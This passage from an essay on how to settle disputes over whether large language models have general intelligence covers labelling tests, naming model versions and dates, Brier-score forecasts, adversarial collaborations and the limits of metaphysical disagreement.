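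In an argument on Leiter Reports, one commenter described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked LLMs to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew it well but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for instance. The commenter thought this was because the models knew the world only through text. Another replied that developers had probably trained the language and vision parts separately and joined them afterwards, and expected models to pass the test within one to three years.

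A model that puts the label "ear" in the wrong place on a drawing may not know what an ear is, or it may have trouble placing labels. One way to test these explanations is to give the model a finished drawing with numbered parts and ask which number is the ear. If it answers correctly, its trouble is more likely to be with placing labels.

The distinction between lacking an ability and being prevented from showing it can excuse any failure if used carelessly. Anyone who blames an obstacle should name it, remove it and show that the failure goes away. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 pass this test, since nearly all its failures disappeared once the software kept the model's reasoning between requests.

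### Ask which system, and when

"Current LLMs" covers many systems, but general intelligence requires one system to have the whole range of abilities. GPT-4.5 did best in Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing test, but a different system reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad a few months later. Anyone who combines such results in an argument has to show that a single model could have achieved them all. Showing this is probably easier now than in February 2026.

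One commenter on Leiter Reports doubted that "an LLM" is a single thing, arguing that nothing in nature separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, or one user's conversation from another's. For a test, it is enough to name the model, its version, the tools it could use and the date.

Dates matter because people keep claiming that AGI has arrived, but about different systems. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made the claim about the models of 2023. Kahn's (2026) *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* reports that Huang made it in March 2026. Huang announced the arrival of AGI again six months later, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Models improved greatly over those three years, so the people who made the claim may have had very different thresholds in mind.

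Sceptics' evidence goes out of date too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues support their claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of most jobs with research from 2023. They also wrote that LLMs struggle with long-horizon reasoning, and that some of the Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure. By November 2026, METR's time horizon for public models had exceeded a day and, as Mint reported, Alpöge and Claude had produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem. Their point that models depend on people to set tasks and check results has held up better, since Alpöge is himself a mathematician.

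The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That figure depends partly on how quickly companies adopt AI, so even if it proves correct, it will be weak evidence about how intelligent the systems are.

### Which parts were verbal, which were factual and which remain

| Point at issue | Kind of disagreement | How to make progress |
|---|---|---|
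| Does intelligence require goals of one's own? | Verbal, unless a system needs them to adapt | Say which meaning you are using |
| Did AGI originally mean something stricter? | Factual, but only about the word | Read the early papers |
| Do models cope when conditions change? | Factual | Test people and models on altered tasks |
| How far do models rely on recall? | Factual | Use new problems and study the networks |
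| Does knowing how a machine works weaken the evidence from its behaviour? | About evidence | Agree in advance how much each result will count |
| Can a computer grasp meaning? | Metaphysical | Argue about the premises |

New results can answer the two questions about what models can do. The question about evidence is harder because people can give the same test different weight, as Maudlin and Chen et al. would.

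Some writers think the original question was a mistake. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question more than to the answer, and notes that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which has its own associations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI approaches and then passes people on a single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. *Six misconceptions about large language models* suggests asking instead which tasks a system can perform reliably and what kinds of agency it has.

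### Working with an opponent

Opponents can prevent some of these arguments by recording their predictions before anyone sees the results. Suppose the tenant and her brother choose a chatbot and twelve leases that nobody has published, and agree that a solicitor will mark the answers. She gives the chatbot a 90% chance on each lease, and he gives it 60%. They can compare their forecasts with the Brier score, which for each lease is

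(forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower average is better. If the chatbot gets eleven leases right, the tenant averages about 0.08 and her brother about 0.18, so she did better. If it gets seven right, she averages 0.34 and he averages 0.24. They tie at nine. Neither of them can decide afterwards that eleven out of twelve was what they had expected all along.

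Researchers can go further and design an experiment with their opponents. In the best-known recent example, supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed in advance on what each predicted, and a wider team then ran the experiments on 256 people. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture.

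The Cogitate Consortium reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the burst at the end and the lasting synchronisation were both largely missing. Some of each theory's other predictions came true. Neither side gave up its theory, but each now has to explain why a prediction it had accepted as a fair test failed.

Chen and colleagues could do something similar with Quattrociocchi and colleagues. The two groups would choose one model and a set of tasks. The critics would decide how to alter the tasks, since they say that modest changes cause failures, and Chen and colleagues would choose the people for comparison. The people and the model would get the same instructions and practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that in many studies only the people get them. Both groups would agree beforehand on how large a drop in the score would count. If the people's score fell by five points and the model's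 by 25, the critics would have good evidence for their view, whereas if both fell by about five, Chen and colleagues would have good evidence for theirs.

### Where the tests fail

The tests help least when a view rests on metaphysics and makes the same predictions as its rival. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) traces the argument in *Nature* to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, regardless of what it is made of. Feser holds that a computer could do the whole job without any understanding.

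Suppose a functionalist and Feser watched the same machine for ten years while it made scientific discoveries, ran a company and never missed a deadline in a lease. The functionalist would call it intelligent, and Feser would call it a superb imitation. They could have made identical predictions at the start, and no experiment they ran together would show which of them was right.

Two people who expect exactly the same behaviour from a machine could still have an important disagreement about whether it understands anything. One commenter on Leiter Reports thought that people ask whether LLMs have human intelligence partly because they need to know whether LLMs are owed moral consideration. If that depends on whether the machine understands anything, the two people might disagree about whether it would be wrong to switch it off.

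They would have to argue about the premises instead. A functionalist could point out that brain cells also respond only to physical signals, and ask how people grasp meaning if computers can't. Feser's answer would depend on his account of human nature, which he defends in *Immortal Souls*, and someone may reject that account for reasons unrelated to computers.
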